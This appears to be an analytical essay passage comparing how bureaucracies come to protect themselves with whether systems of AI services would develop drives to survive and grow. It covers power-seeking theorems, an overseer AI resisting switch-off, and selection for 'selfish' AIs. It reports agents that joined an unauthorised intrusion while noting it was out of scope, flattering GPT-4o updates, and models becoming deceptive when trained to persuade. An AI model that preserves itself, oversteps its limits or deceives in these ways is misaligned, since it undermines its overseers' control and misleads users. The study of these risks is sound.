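An organization's purposes can also change without anybody wanting them to, as the sociologist Robert Merton described in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An office needs reliable staff, so it trains them to follow the rules strictly and to feel that doing so is a duty. To be safe, it instills a stronger sense of duty than the work needs. Clerks who have followed a rule for years then follow it even when it defeats its purpose. This is called goal displacement, because following the rule has replaced the rule's purpose as the goal.

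Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. When Balchen applied to become an American citizen, officials ruled that he had not lived in the United States for five years without a break, because he had been in Antarctica on an American expedition, at a base on land that Americans claimed. The residence rule presumably exists to check that applicants have a real connection with the country, which Balchen had just shown by serving on the expedition.

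Merton thought careers made this worse, because pay scales and pensions reward people who conform. But the habit could survive without those rewards. Davekasten mentions safety inspectors who wrote up minor violations that were easy to prove and spent less effort on more serious health hazards that were hard to measure. An inspector might do this to look productive or because they think finding violations is the job.

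The organization itself can become the end in the same way. Downs says that as bureaus age, their goals shift from doing the work well to maintaining their structures. In Merton's explanation, the same people gradually change their aims, whereas Downs thinks different people take charge. As Kling summarizes it in *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations*, a growing organization attracts climbers, and when growth slows, conservers, who protect their own comfort, come to dominate. An old bureau would look much the same from outside under either explanation.

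### Telling commitment from self-interest

An official who wants a larger budget to do more good will probably justify it the same way as one who wants a better title. Even what they admit in private might not reveal the difference, since people readily believe that what is good for them is good for the public. Observers can tell their motives apart only when the officials must choose between the budget and the mission.

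Sometimes the money comes with a task that the official thinks is wrong for the agency. Hoover turned down drug work, and Agriculture tried to give up food stamps. These refusals rule out a simple wish for the largest budget, but some selfish officials would have refused too. A conserver would want to avoid the trouble, and Patrick Dunleavy's bureau-shaping officials would happily give up food stamps because nearly all of that money goes to recipients.

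Better evidence comes from officials who lose something themselves. Mitchell gave up his career for air power. Pinchot attacked the interior secretary's handling of public land in 1910, and President Taft dismissed him. Both men must have known the risk. But they are famous because they were unusually outspoken, so their cases are weak evidence about the typical official. Neither was protecting his organization at the time, and an official who cares more about a policy than about his post can cause trouble for the agency that employs him.

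Survey evidence also does not fit the mission account well. That account predicts that executives who believe strongly in their programs will want more money for them, but the health officials in Julie Dolan's surveys wanted less spending on several of their own programs than the public did. This would not have surprised Wilson, who never thought officials cared most about budgets. He also doubted that self-interest could explain ordinary good conduct. The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* reports his view that rational choice theory explained why career criminals break laws but not why most public servants try to carry them out faithfully.

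The evidence supports commitment to the mission as a real motive, especially for wanting independence, but commitment is less convincing as an explanation of budget growth. Most of the officials involved also have a mix of commitment and self-interest, as Downs said of zealots and advocates.

### Programs with an assigned goal

An AI service has no career, but it can have an assigned goal. If officials seek budgets and independence for the sake of their mission, an AI service whose goal takes long enough to reach may show some of the same behavior.

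As with the laboratory's director, a program's behavior depends largely on whether its goal names a result or an organization. A program told to keep a city's water safe is like Downs's zealot without the desire for power. A program told to prepare the laboratory's annual budget request has been assigned the role of advocate, and will present the best case for the laboratory whether or not the laboratory deserves the money. A government could easily give every department a program like this.

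Some of the problems in Gailmard and Patty's model would disappear with programs. A program does not leave for better pay, so nobody has to give it discretion to make it stay. Gailmard and Patty also note that neutral competence becomes possible if officials and the legislature want exactly the same thing. They think this is rare among people, partly because legislatures change their aims faster than agencies can change their staff. Operators can change a program's goal more quickly, but they have to notice that it needs changing. If the program that runs the dam still has last year's target, greater skill will only make it keep the water closer to the wrong level.

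Goal displacement is a greater risk, because a program may learn how to pursue a goal without learning what the goal is. The officials in Balchen's case could at least have asked what the residence rule was for, but a program trained only to apply the rule would have no other basis for its decisions.

The mission account also predicts that some programs will turn work away. If a police department's software chooses its cases and is scored on the share it solves, it can raise its score by turning down cases that are hard to solve. Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for the same reason.

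## The case that an aggregate of AI services would acquire drives

Police software that turns down hard cases is one program with a badly chosen score, and its operators can fix the score once they notice. A drive that belonged to a whole system of programs, each doing its own job properly, would be harder to fix. Drexler expects such a system to show nothing stronger than tropisms as long as people keep each service's task limited. His critics doubt that people will keep the tasks limited, or that limiting them is enough.

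### When nobody needs the chief executive

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on CAIS* (2019) after several conversations with Drexler (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services"). He thinks AI services will likely be able to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single machine that can do them all. But he expects the resulting system to behave much more like one agent with an open-ended goal than Drexler expects.

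Ngo argues from efficiency. Suppose a chief executive spends two days reviewing each plan that an AI service proposes, and overrules one in fifty. If she is right only half the time when she overrules a plan, her reviews delay every decision without improving decisions on average. Ngo sees no reason for a company to keep such an executive. Once people like her have gone, he expects the narrow services to merge into one system that both makes decisions and carries them out, and its owners may well give it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

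Owners could reach a similar result without choosing such a goal. A person or program has to combine the services for each new task, and Ngo thinks this requires a broad understanding of the world. A program that does this, which he calls an overseer, would also have to carry out complex plans and monitor the results, so developers would probably have to reward it in training for results over very long periods. Like the water laboratory's director with a twenty-period goal, an overseer trained on three-year plans would have a reason to protect itself, and it could use all the other services.

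Ngo guesses that Drexler would answer by building the overseer out of limited services. They would then disagree about whether it could compete with an overseer trained as a single unit. Ngo doubts it, because many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, while writing his comments he had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he can't see how separate services would share that work. Developers could let the parts and their connections emerge from training, but then nobody would know what task each part performed. Ngo says calling those parts services would be like calling each lobe of the human brain a service.

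The best reply is that owners can choose an overseer that performs somewhat worse but is safer, for instance by scoring it only on each year's results. This costs them money if rivals use better-performing overseers, so it works best if a law or an insurer requires it of everyone.

The goal Ngo worries about, maximizing shareholder value, also differs from the one that makes managers defend their companies. Michael Jensen's oil companies wasted their spare cash because their managers did not maximize shareholder value. A system that did would have returned the cash and recommended selling or closing the company whenever that paid the shareholders more. It would still have a reason to fight a regulator who wanted to switch it off, or a rule that cut profits. If Ngo is right, the system would therefore protect its owners' money, and would protect the company only when doing so makes them money.

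This argument depends only on competition between firms, tasks that are hard to divide, and owners willing to set an open-ended goal, so it does not rely on evidence that ministries resist closure. Ngo concedes that systems of services are significantly less likely than unified agents to cause an existential catastrophe, though he expects unified agents to overtake them eventually.

### A decision that most members reject

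A group can also reach conclusions that its members don't share, even without an overseer. This idea is central to *Group Agency* (2011), in which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organized groups are agents in their own right.

Suppose the government plans to close the water laboratory, and the laboratory's board of three has a rule for deciding what to do. The laboratory will lobby if closure would harm public health *and* lobbying would prevent it, and otherwise it won't. The members judge the matter like this:

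| Member | Would closure harm public health? | Would lobbying prevent it? | Should the laboratory lobby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. If the board votes only on the last question, it won't lobby, but it can't explain why, because a majority accepts both conditions for lobbying. If it has to give reasons for its decisions and follow its rule, it must lobby even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. Courts face the same problem when judges disagree about the grounds for a verdict, and legal scholars call it the *doctrinal paradox*.

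The result is more extreme if the laboratory must also be able to afford the lobbying and each member says no to a different one of the three questions. Every question then passes by two votes to one, so the board must lobby even though no member thinks it should.

The same thing could happen with programs. If three forecasting services answered the questions and a fourth program combined their answers, the system could campaign for its own budget even if none of the forecasters favored a campaign. Drexler's own voting example showed that a group may have no consistent preferences. List and Pettit instead use related results to argue that a group that does keep its views consistent can't always take the majority's answer to each question, so its views are partly its own.

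But this kind of voting has no bias toward survival. Suppose the board will accept closure if the city's water is reliably clean and another laboratory could take over the tests. The same pattern of votes then requires the board to accept closure, although two of its members oppose it. The rule, which somebody has to write, determines whether voting produces self-preservation that few members want or removes self-preservation that most of them want.

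In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) describes an agent as having something like beliefs about how things are, something like goals, and the ability to act on both. He argues that firms, courts and states can meet these conditions, and describes them as a special case of AI, with "hardware" made of people and procedures instead of electronics. He thinks group agents are real because social scientists can't explain the behavior of firms and states without treating them as agents. He also suggests that a profit-maximizing firm fits the economist's picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human being does.

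List thinks cooperation alone doesn't create an agent. When workers go on strike, or villagers join together to provide something they all need, the individuals are still the ones acting. This gives Drexler a good reply, because many systems of services would look more like a market than a board. A thousand customers who order translations, forecasts and deliveries from competing suppliers have no common procedure for forming beliefs or choosing goals. According to Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), the AI company Anthropic has likewise observed that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each system.

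The reply is weaker for a company that arranges its services as a hierarchy, with a shared plan and a record of past decisions. That company might well be running a group agent, but the agent wouldn't necessarily want to last. Three judges who decide one appeal together may also count as a group agent, and they disband after the ruling without asking for another case.

The two parts of this argument rest on different evidence. The arithmetic of the votes holds for any members, human or not. The claim that groups really have goals rests on social scientists' success in explaining human organizations. Those explanations may work partly because the people in charge have goals of their own, which the services would lack.

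### Theorems about seeking power

Some researchers have tried to prove, without relying on examples from human life, that an agent would seek power under many different goals. The best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), studies an agent that moves among possible situations, called *states*. A *reward function* sets the reward the agent receives in each state, and an *optimal policy* is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

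Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they ask how well an agent that starts in a given state could do on average over many possible reward functions. Their first example has three options:

- The agent can switch itself off and stay off.
- It can enter a room on the left with two positions. It can stay in one of them, but it has to leave the other after each visit.
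- It can enter a room on the right with two positions and stay in either.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off gets that state's reward, which is 0.5 on average. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle in the better of the two positions, and the better of two random numbers averages about 0.67. The average for the left-hand room is about 0.59 if each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. An agent has more power in this sense when it has more options.

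In their main result, Turner and colleagues prove, roughly, that if one choice leaves an agent with all the options of another and more, most ways of assigning rewards make the first choice at least as good. For example, suppose an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, and it can either switch off or settle in any of ten other states. Of all the ways to assign eleven different rewards to these eleven states, one in eleven gives the highest reward to being switched off. In the other ten-elevenths, about 91%, the agent does better by staying on.

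This tendency depends on the agent looking ahead. Turner and colleagues note that if rewards are random and the agent counts only the next one, it is equally likely to prefer either room, which matches the laboratory example. They also say that their proof covers optimal behavior, and they leave extending it to trained systems for future work.

An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) concerns resources rather than survival. They divide a universe into regions and show when an agent would take resources from one region to benefit another. For example, a forecasting program might share a data center with a backup program. If its score ignores backups, it will take the backup program's computing time whenever this improves its forecasts. If its score counts backups, but the worst backup failure would lower the score by only 3 points, it will still take computing time that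 would raise the score by 5.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) finds that both models support much weaker conclusions than the fears people base on them. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that something would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent would actually pursue it, and that the agent would pursue it so far that it permanently takes control from humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) extends the criticism to other leading defenses of instrumental convergence and concludes that none supports a version strong enough for the argument about humanity losing control.

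The gap between modest and catastrophic power-seeking matters less for a comparison with government bureaus, because a bureau can ask for a bigger budget every year without taking over anything. If the theorems showed only that a system of AI services would resist closure as stubbornly as a bureau does, they would support the inference from organizations to AI services.

Another of Thorstad's objections applies at any scale. The theorems rely on counting possible reward functions, but designers don't choose rewards at random. A person who meets an old lady in the street could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of those acts would make helping her the wrong choice, but we can't infer from this what a reasonably decent person will do. Likewise, the forecasting program in the data center would leave the backups alone if its designers set the penalty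 for a failure at 30 points instead of 3.

Thorstad also shows how easily the count can change. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and there are still ten others, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 110, again about 91%. By the same reasoning, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland. A defender of the theorems could reply that a clever agent would treat the sheep-counting states as one, since they are much the same. But then the result depends on how the agent values its options, not just on how many it has. If the defender instead accepts the conclusion, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

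The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, likewise finds that assuming almost nothing about an agent's goals supports only limited conclusions. According to Thorstad, Gallow shows that such an agent would tend to keep its options open, preserve its current goals and leave less of the future to chance. This result doesn't extend to taking power from people, since a world with fewer people to deal with may offer fewer options. Gallow also gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery. Most of Drexler's services have goals of this sort.

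The theorems also describe one agent with one reward function, and a collection of services may not have either. They apply to the aggregate only if something makes it act as one agent, such as Ngo's overseer or a procedure like the board's. In that case they show, without relying on the history of human organizations, why a long-term goal that its designers chose carelessly would tend to come with a reason to stay switched on.

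### Staff who refuse

Organizations depend on people, who don't always do what the organization requires. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human workers, customers and supporters. As AI takes over these roles, institutions could drift away from what people want even if no AI system tries to seize power.

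*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025), a self-published book, lists some of the ways staff restrain an institution. Employees refuse to do things they think are wrong, or do them and then tell the public. Soldiers may refuse to fire on civilians, which makes it harder to stage a coup. If enough people leave, the institution can't function. Fisher argues that full automation would remove all these restraints and leave power with whoever runs the institution.

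The same restraints limit self-preservation. A ministry that wants to hide a failed program from the legislature needs analysts to write the misleading report, managers to approve it and a press officer to publicize it, and any of them can expose the plan to a journalist. Staff can also restrain growth because they don't want the extra work, like the "quiet life" managers who avoided opening new plants. An AI service indifferent to its workload would take on the work unless somebody had given it a reason not to.

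Fisher claims that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, but history gives reasons for doubt. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. He went to prison, and the army went in without him and killed many civilians. One refusal stops an organization only if it can't find a replacement, and large organizations usually can. This argument relies on the human record more than the others do, and that record is mixed.

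Developers can reply that they can also train AI systems to refuse. A trained refusal might even be more reliable than a human one, because a program has no job to lose. Suppose ten officials know of an improper plan and each independently has a 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one will is about 65%. If copies of one AI model that always act alike replace all ten, the public is better off when the model exposes such plans 99% of the time. But if the model exposes them only 10% of the time, the chance of exposure drops from 65% to 10%, because the ten copies provide no more protection than one.

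The model's training therefore matters more than the training of any one official, and the people who pay for it may not want the same refusals as the public. A company has good reason to buy software that refuses to help customers commit fraud, but much less reason to buy software that reports the company's own misconduct. Human employees can act on their consciences and report misconduct whether or not their employers want them to. A government could require AI systems to do the same, but the government may be the institution that most needs restraining.

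A program may also recognize that something is wrong and do it anyway. Großmann describes what investigators found when agents from OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Some agents recognized that the attack was unintended and still took part. One noted that it was "outside intended scope", then gave two reasons for continuing: the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it". People in organizations make the same excuse, so this doesn't show that programs are worse than people.

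Großmann concludes more generally that a group can behave badly even when each of its members behaves well. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organizations of several AI agents reached their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned with what people wanted. A program that refuses a single bad request may still fail to prevent harm that arises from many individually harmless requests. Similarly, a press officer, a budget office and lawyers can together keep a ministry open without any of them receiving an order that a decent person would refuse.

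If this argument is right, human organizations may show weaker drives than organizations of AI services would, because the people in them hold them back. On the self-interest account, the services would show weaker drives, because they have no careers to protect. Which effect is larger may depend on which people an organization replaces first. The personal stakes that push it to grow seem to belong mostly to the few people at the top, while those who might refuse or leak work at every level. A ministry that automated its clerks, analysts and press officers but kept its senior officials would lose most of the people who might restrain it and keep most of those with a stake in its growth.

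## Selection and dependence on outside resources

Some theories explain an organization's growth, or lack of it, by what its staff do. According to others, closures and outside funders determine which organizations remain, so the survivors would look determined to last even if nobody in them cared about lasting.

### Success without foresight

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected to economists' usual assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that nobody can follow this rule when the future is uncertain, because every action has a range of possible results, and one plan may have both a higher average profit and a higher risk of ruin than another. He proposed instead that firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever reasoning led to those results.

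Alchian imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has gas stations, so an economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be. If the gas moves to another road, some of the stranded travelers set off again, and the traffic pattern changes although no one has changed roads. His other example is a plant on the sunny side of a building. The leaves that happen to get more light grow faster, so the plant seems to have sought the sun. Drexler took the word "tropism" from this kind of growth.

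Athenarium's *Uncertainty and the guide to action* quotes Alchian's view that motivation and foresight are sufficient to explain success but "not necessary". Alchian did not claim that business people lack foresight.

The same reasoning applies to bureaus, except that a bureau survives by persuading a legislature to fund it again, whereas a firm has to earn more than it spends. Selection therefore tends to remove firms that spend too much on protecting their managers, and to remove bureaus that legislators don't mind losing.

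Selection can also be weak. Alchian notes that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as someone wins a race even when every runner loafs. The economist Sidney Winter later objected that other firms can't learn from a success that nobody understands, and that inefficient firms can survive for a long time when they face little competition.

### A thousand public bodies

Suppose a country has 1,000 public bodies. Half protect themselves, for example by lobbying, and 3% of these close each year. The other half do not, and 10% of them close each year. The bodies never change their habits, and no new ones open.

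| Year | Bodies that protect themselves | Bodies that don't | Share that protect themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 10 | 369 | 174 | 68% |
| 20 | 272 | 61 | 82% |
| 30 | 201 | 21 | 90% |

In year 30, nine out of ten surviving organizations protect themselves, although none of them learned to do so. A researcher who studied only these survivors could easily conclude that organizations learn self-protection as they get older, because the 778 that closed would be missing from the sample.

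New bodies weaken the effect. If the government replaces every body that closes, and half of the replacements protect themselves, the share of bodies that protect themselves eventually settles at about 77%. It would keep rising past 90% only if founders of new bodies copied the survivors.

Selection can also make budgets grow even when no bodies close. Suppose two groups of public bodies start with equal budgets. One group asks for 3% more each year and gets it, while the other group's budget stays the same. After 30 years, 71% of the money goes to the group that kept asking for more.

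The example doesn't specify how the first 500 bodies protect themselves. They might lobby, do better work, or annoy fewer people. Selection favors whatever lowers the risk of closure. If good work lowers it most, the survivors will be good at their work, and it would be unfair to call them bent on survival.

Old age isn't proof of skill either, since 21 of the unprotected bodies also last 30 years. Alchian illustrates this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss no longer leads. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A company's survival for a hundred years is therefore little evidence of skill unless we know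 how many similar companies started out.

### Why survivors are hard to change

The example assumes that organizations keep their habits. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave reasons to think that real ones often do. Managers have already spent money on buildings and training, they have limited information, and reorganizing upsets people with influence. Hannan and Freeman therefore expected much of the change among organizations to come from some closing and others opening, and argued that researchers had paid too much attention to how organizations adapt.

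In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Hannan and Freeman attribute organizations' resistance to change to selection. Customers and funders prefer organizations that do the same thing reliably and can account for their decisions. A hospital that receives a complaint, for example, needs to show that its doctors followed accepted practice. This requires routines that work the same way every day, and those routines are hard to change. Hannan and Freeman call this difficulty *structural inertia*. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) summarize the theory as predicting that inertia grows with age and size, and that trying to change an organization's core raises its risk of failure.

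Tests of the second prediction have had mixed results. Kelly and Amburgey studied airlines in the United States and did not find that changes in core features made failure more likely. Two years later, with William Barnett, they reported in *Resetting the Clock* that Finnish newspapers were more likely to close soon after changing their content or how often they were published, but that this added risk faded with time. The prediction may hold for some kinds of organization and not others.

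Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) turned the argument into a theorem in *The evolution of inertia*. In a population without newcomers, the median level of inertia rises over time. Selection favors inertia more strongly when an organization's parts depend on each other in intricate ways and when its structure is opaque. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they are not evidence that real organizations behave this way. But the conditions of intricate dependence and opaque structure would fit a large collection of AI services whose connections nobody fully understands.

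Inertia explains resistance to reform better than resistance to closure. An organization that can't change may fail sooner when its surroundings change. Inertia also doesn't lead anyone to ask for a larger budget.

### Power over the organization

Resource dependence theory gives a more direct reason to seek growth. Its main text, *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978), starts from the sociologist Richard Emerson's account of power, in which A has power over B if A controls something that B values and can't easily get elsewhere. Two organizations can have this power over each other. According to *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009), the carmaker General Motors needed Fisher Body because few others could supply car bodies in large numbers, and Fisher needed General Motors because it bought most of the bodies Fisher made.

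An organization in this position tries to reduce its dependence, and Davis and Cobb arrange its options from the least to the most constraining. The water laboratory from the earlier example, which depends on one city for its money, might use them like this:

| Tactic | What the laboratory could do |
|---|---|
| Find alternatives | Test water for neighboring towns |
| Join an association | Lobby with other laboratories for a law requiring independent tests |
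| Form a joint venture | Open a shared research center with a university |
| Bring the powerful inside | Give the city's health officer a seat on its board |
| Merge | Combine with the company that supplies its chemicals |

Growth can also help an organization survive. Pfeffer and Salancik thought that large organizations could resist pressure for longer and had more time to notice threats, so their theory explains why even a director who doesn't care about a grander title might want a bigger laboratory. Diversification, or moving into unrelated work, also helps because the organization then depends less on any one customer.

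Organizations can also get the government to change the rules. Davis and Cobb describe a large real estate firm in Michigan that faced an unwanted out-of-state takeover bid. The firm persuaded the state legislature to pass a law that blocked the bid. The law was supposedly meant to save local jobs, and these included the jobs of the firm's managers.

### What the tests found

Most of the evidence comes from mergers. Pfeffer's original test, published in 1972, covered 854 large American mergers between 1948 and 1969. For each manufacturing industry, he compared the share of its mergers that involved each of the other industries with the share of its 1947 trade done with that industry. If firms merge to control the partners they depend on, the two shares should match.

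They did match, but how closely varied widely by industry. *Finkelstein 1997*, the blogger snowclearing's (2019) reading notes on a later replication, gives correlations from 0.31 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

*Interindustry merger patterns and resource dependence* (Finkelstein, 1997) replicated Pfeffer's work and found the same effect, but concluded that more refined methods greatly reduced its explanatory power. One problem was that Pfeffer had counted mergers between firms in the same industry. Such firms often trade with each other, but they may merge to get rid of a competitor. Including these mergers reportedly made the effect look two and a half to three times as strong as it was.

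Trade between industries seems to affect mergers. Ahern and Harford (2014) linked merger waves to the network of customers and suppliers that connects industries. Firms seeking independence could produce this pattern, but so could firms that buy suppliers because owning them is cheaper than negotiating with them. Scott and Davis, in *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations*, think the evidence on the whole favors resource dependence, because most acquisitions fail to improve performance and investors often mark down the buyer's shares. These poor results are a reason to doubt the efficiency explanation, but they could also come from managers who buy firms to build empires.

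The evidence on company boards is weaker. Pfeffer and Salancik reported that firms in moderately concentrated industries often shared directors with competitors. Davis and Cobb point out that American law has banned this since 1914. Many of these firms probably only appeared to be competitors because the data used broad industry categories, one of which grouped the drug company Merck with the cosmetics company Avon and a paint manufacturer. Firms also avoid giving a board seat to a powerful supplier, since the supplier could use its knowledge of the firm's plans when negotiating prices. Scott and Davis report that fewer than 5% of large corporations in the 1990s had an executive of a major buyer or supplier on the board.

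*Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (Drees and Heugens, 2013) combined 157 tests of the theory. The figures below come from an accepted manuscript that covered 147 tests. The figures are standardized, so 0.08 means that an organization one standard deviation more dependent than average had 0.08 standard deviations more of the arrangement being studied.

| Arrangement | Link with dependence | Link with later autonomy |
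|---|---|---|
| Shared directors | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Alliances | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Joint ventures | 0.07 | None |
| Bringing work in-house | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Mergers | 0.09 | None |

All the links with dependence are in the direction Pfeffer and Salancik predicted, but they are small. If these were simple correlations, dependence would account for about 2% of the variation in bringing work in-house and less than 1% for each of the other arrangements. The last column fits the theory less well, since firms that merged were no more autonomous, even though a merger is the most drastic way to escape dependence. Drees and Heugens expected a weak effect here, because a merger ties up money and commits the firm to one partner.

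Critics have called resource dependence an appealing metaphor that researchers cite more often than they test. Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, analyzed how management scholars had used the idea and found the criticism partly justified. Dependence is probably a real influence on organizations, but one of many, and a modest one in the behavior researchers have measured.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

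Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is the best-known case study of what an organization gives up for outside support, which correlations can't show. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, control floods, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor region of the American South. Private power companies fought it in court, and many local people distrusted an agency run from outside the state governments.

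The TVA's leaders promised to work through local institutions. They handed much of the farm program to the region's state agricultural colleges, whose advisers already worked in the counties. The colleges were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers. In return, the TVA gained defenders in the region and in Washington.

Selznick called this *co-optation*, in which an organization brings outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. In what he called formal co-optation, the outsiders share responsibility for decisions but get little power over them, as with some of the local associations that helped run TVA programs. Informal co-optation, which the colleges had, gives outsiders real influence, often without public acknowledgment. Scott and Davis describe the bargain as "trading sovereignty for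 support".

The TVA made substantial concessions. It had planned to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs, but changed this policy after its agricultural staff opposed it. It sided with the colleges against other federal farm agencies, including one that helped poor tenants. Colleges for Black students got almost no part in the program.

The leaders planned part of this. They knew that they needed local support and chose how to get it. But nobody seems to have planned the retreat on public land, which happened because staff in one department did what their partners in the colleges considered good farm policy. These staff come close to being bounded members, and together they moved a large agency away from one of its aims while strengthening its position. Outside pressure wasn't the only cause, since one of the TVA's first three directors, Harcourt Morgan, had been president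 of the University of Tennessee and already believed in working through the colleges.

### What requires a manager who plans

Resource dependence theory relies on someone noticing the dependence and choosing a response, although it is often presented as a theory of the environment. Davis and Cobb summarize it as advice to top managers. They also report that the theory describes the people in charge as wanting to keep their own autonomy and ensure the organization survives. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, similarly traces differences in organizations' behavior to differences in management decisions. Much of this account therefore belongs with explanations based on self-interest or commitment to the mission, but it adds a reason why managers with either motive would end up using the same tactics.

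Selection can explain steady habits, such as asking for slightly more money every year or refusing to change procedures, even if nobody remembers why they began. Responses to surprises are harder to explain this way. Selection might leave Michigan with firms that have good lawyers, but somebody still has to draft a bill against a takeover bid that arrived last week.

Selection is also slow, because it works only as organizations close. In the example, 778 closures moved the share of self-protecting bodies from 50% to 90%. Copying speeds up the change. Alchian thought that firms often imitate whatever seems to have worked for others, which takes some attention but no understanding of why it worked. A new agency that copies an old agency's budget request may copy its methods of self-defense without knowing it.

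The two theories also differ on how much freedom organizations have. Selection works best when a small disadvantage is fatal, whereas Scott and Davis say that resource dependence assumes a good deal of slack, especially for large organizations. Resource dependence is a better fit for a large ministry that seldom faces closure, and selection for a market full of small firms.

### Selection among AI products

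Selection doesn't require personal stakes, so it can act on AI products too. Companies offer many versions, keep the ones that people use and pay for, and often build new models using data and methods from earlier ones.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will push companies and armies to give AI systems more work and more freedom, because those that insist on human approval will fall behind. Developers will then keep and copy the systems that do best under competition, and he expects many of these to be "selfish". He uses the word as biologists do, for behavior that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A system that misleads its users, gains influence or is hard to switch off may spread because those traits help it stay in use and be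 copied. Hendrycks thinks people can counteract this by choosing AI systems' goals carefully, building in safeguards and cooperating to reduce competitive pressure.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees, and that the more closely people direct it, the less reason there is to expect selfishness. They compare AI development to domestication, as Drexler does in his example of dairy cattle. Even in a ruthless market, customers may want obedient systems and developers may select for them. But they accept Hendrycks's conclusion for systems that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing with one another.

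The disagreement is mainly about who does the selecting and what they can see. A farmer can easily tell whether a cow is docile, but a company that keeps whichever assistant has the most returning customers sees only that they return. An assistant may bring people back by being useful, by flattering them, or by leaving work unfinished so that they have to come back. If the company doesn't check which, it isn't choosing the trait it selects for, as a breeder does, even though its staff approve every release.

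Software could also make selection much faster than among ministries. If a company reviews its assistants every month and drops 3% of one kind and 10% of the other, the first kind's share grows from 50% to 90% in 30 months instead of 30 years. If the company replaces the dropped assistants with copies of the survivors, that share reaches about 99% after 60 months. Among public bodies with new founders, the share leveled off at 77%.

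There is some recent evidence of selection for traits that nobody intended. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in small trials had liked the new version. People noticed the problem and reversed the change, as Boudry and Friederich would expect of breeders, but only after the update had reached the public.

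Batu El and James Zou tested this kind of pressure in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over audiences simulated by language models. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14%. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. The models became less honest even when instructed to be truthful. The exact figures may not carry over to human audiences, and the experiment measured deception rather than self-preservation.

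The later history of GPT-4o comes closer to self-preservation. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they missed its warmth, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. The model did nothing to save itself, but its manner, which training had shaped partly to please people, gave users a reason to defend it, much as the TVA's farm program gave the colleges a reason to defend the TVA. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

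AI companies also show resource dependence. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft for its computing power, but in 2025 it signed large contracts with other suppliers, including Oracle and Amazon. It also made a deal with the chipmaker AMD that could give it up to about 10% of AMD's shares. Both tactics fit Pfeffer and Salancik's theory, but people with plans and personal stakes chose them. Evidence about AI services would be stronger if a purchasing program, told only to keep a service running, began to spread its orders among suppliers and seek long contracts. Those would be sensible purchasing decisions, but they would also make the service harder to cut off.

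Outsiders can't yet repeat the survivor calculation for real AI products, because companies rarely publish which versions they dropped or why.

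## Software that survives because others depend on it

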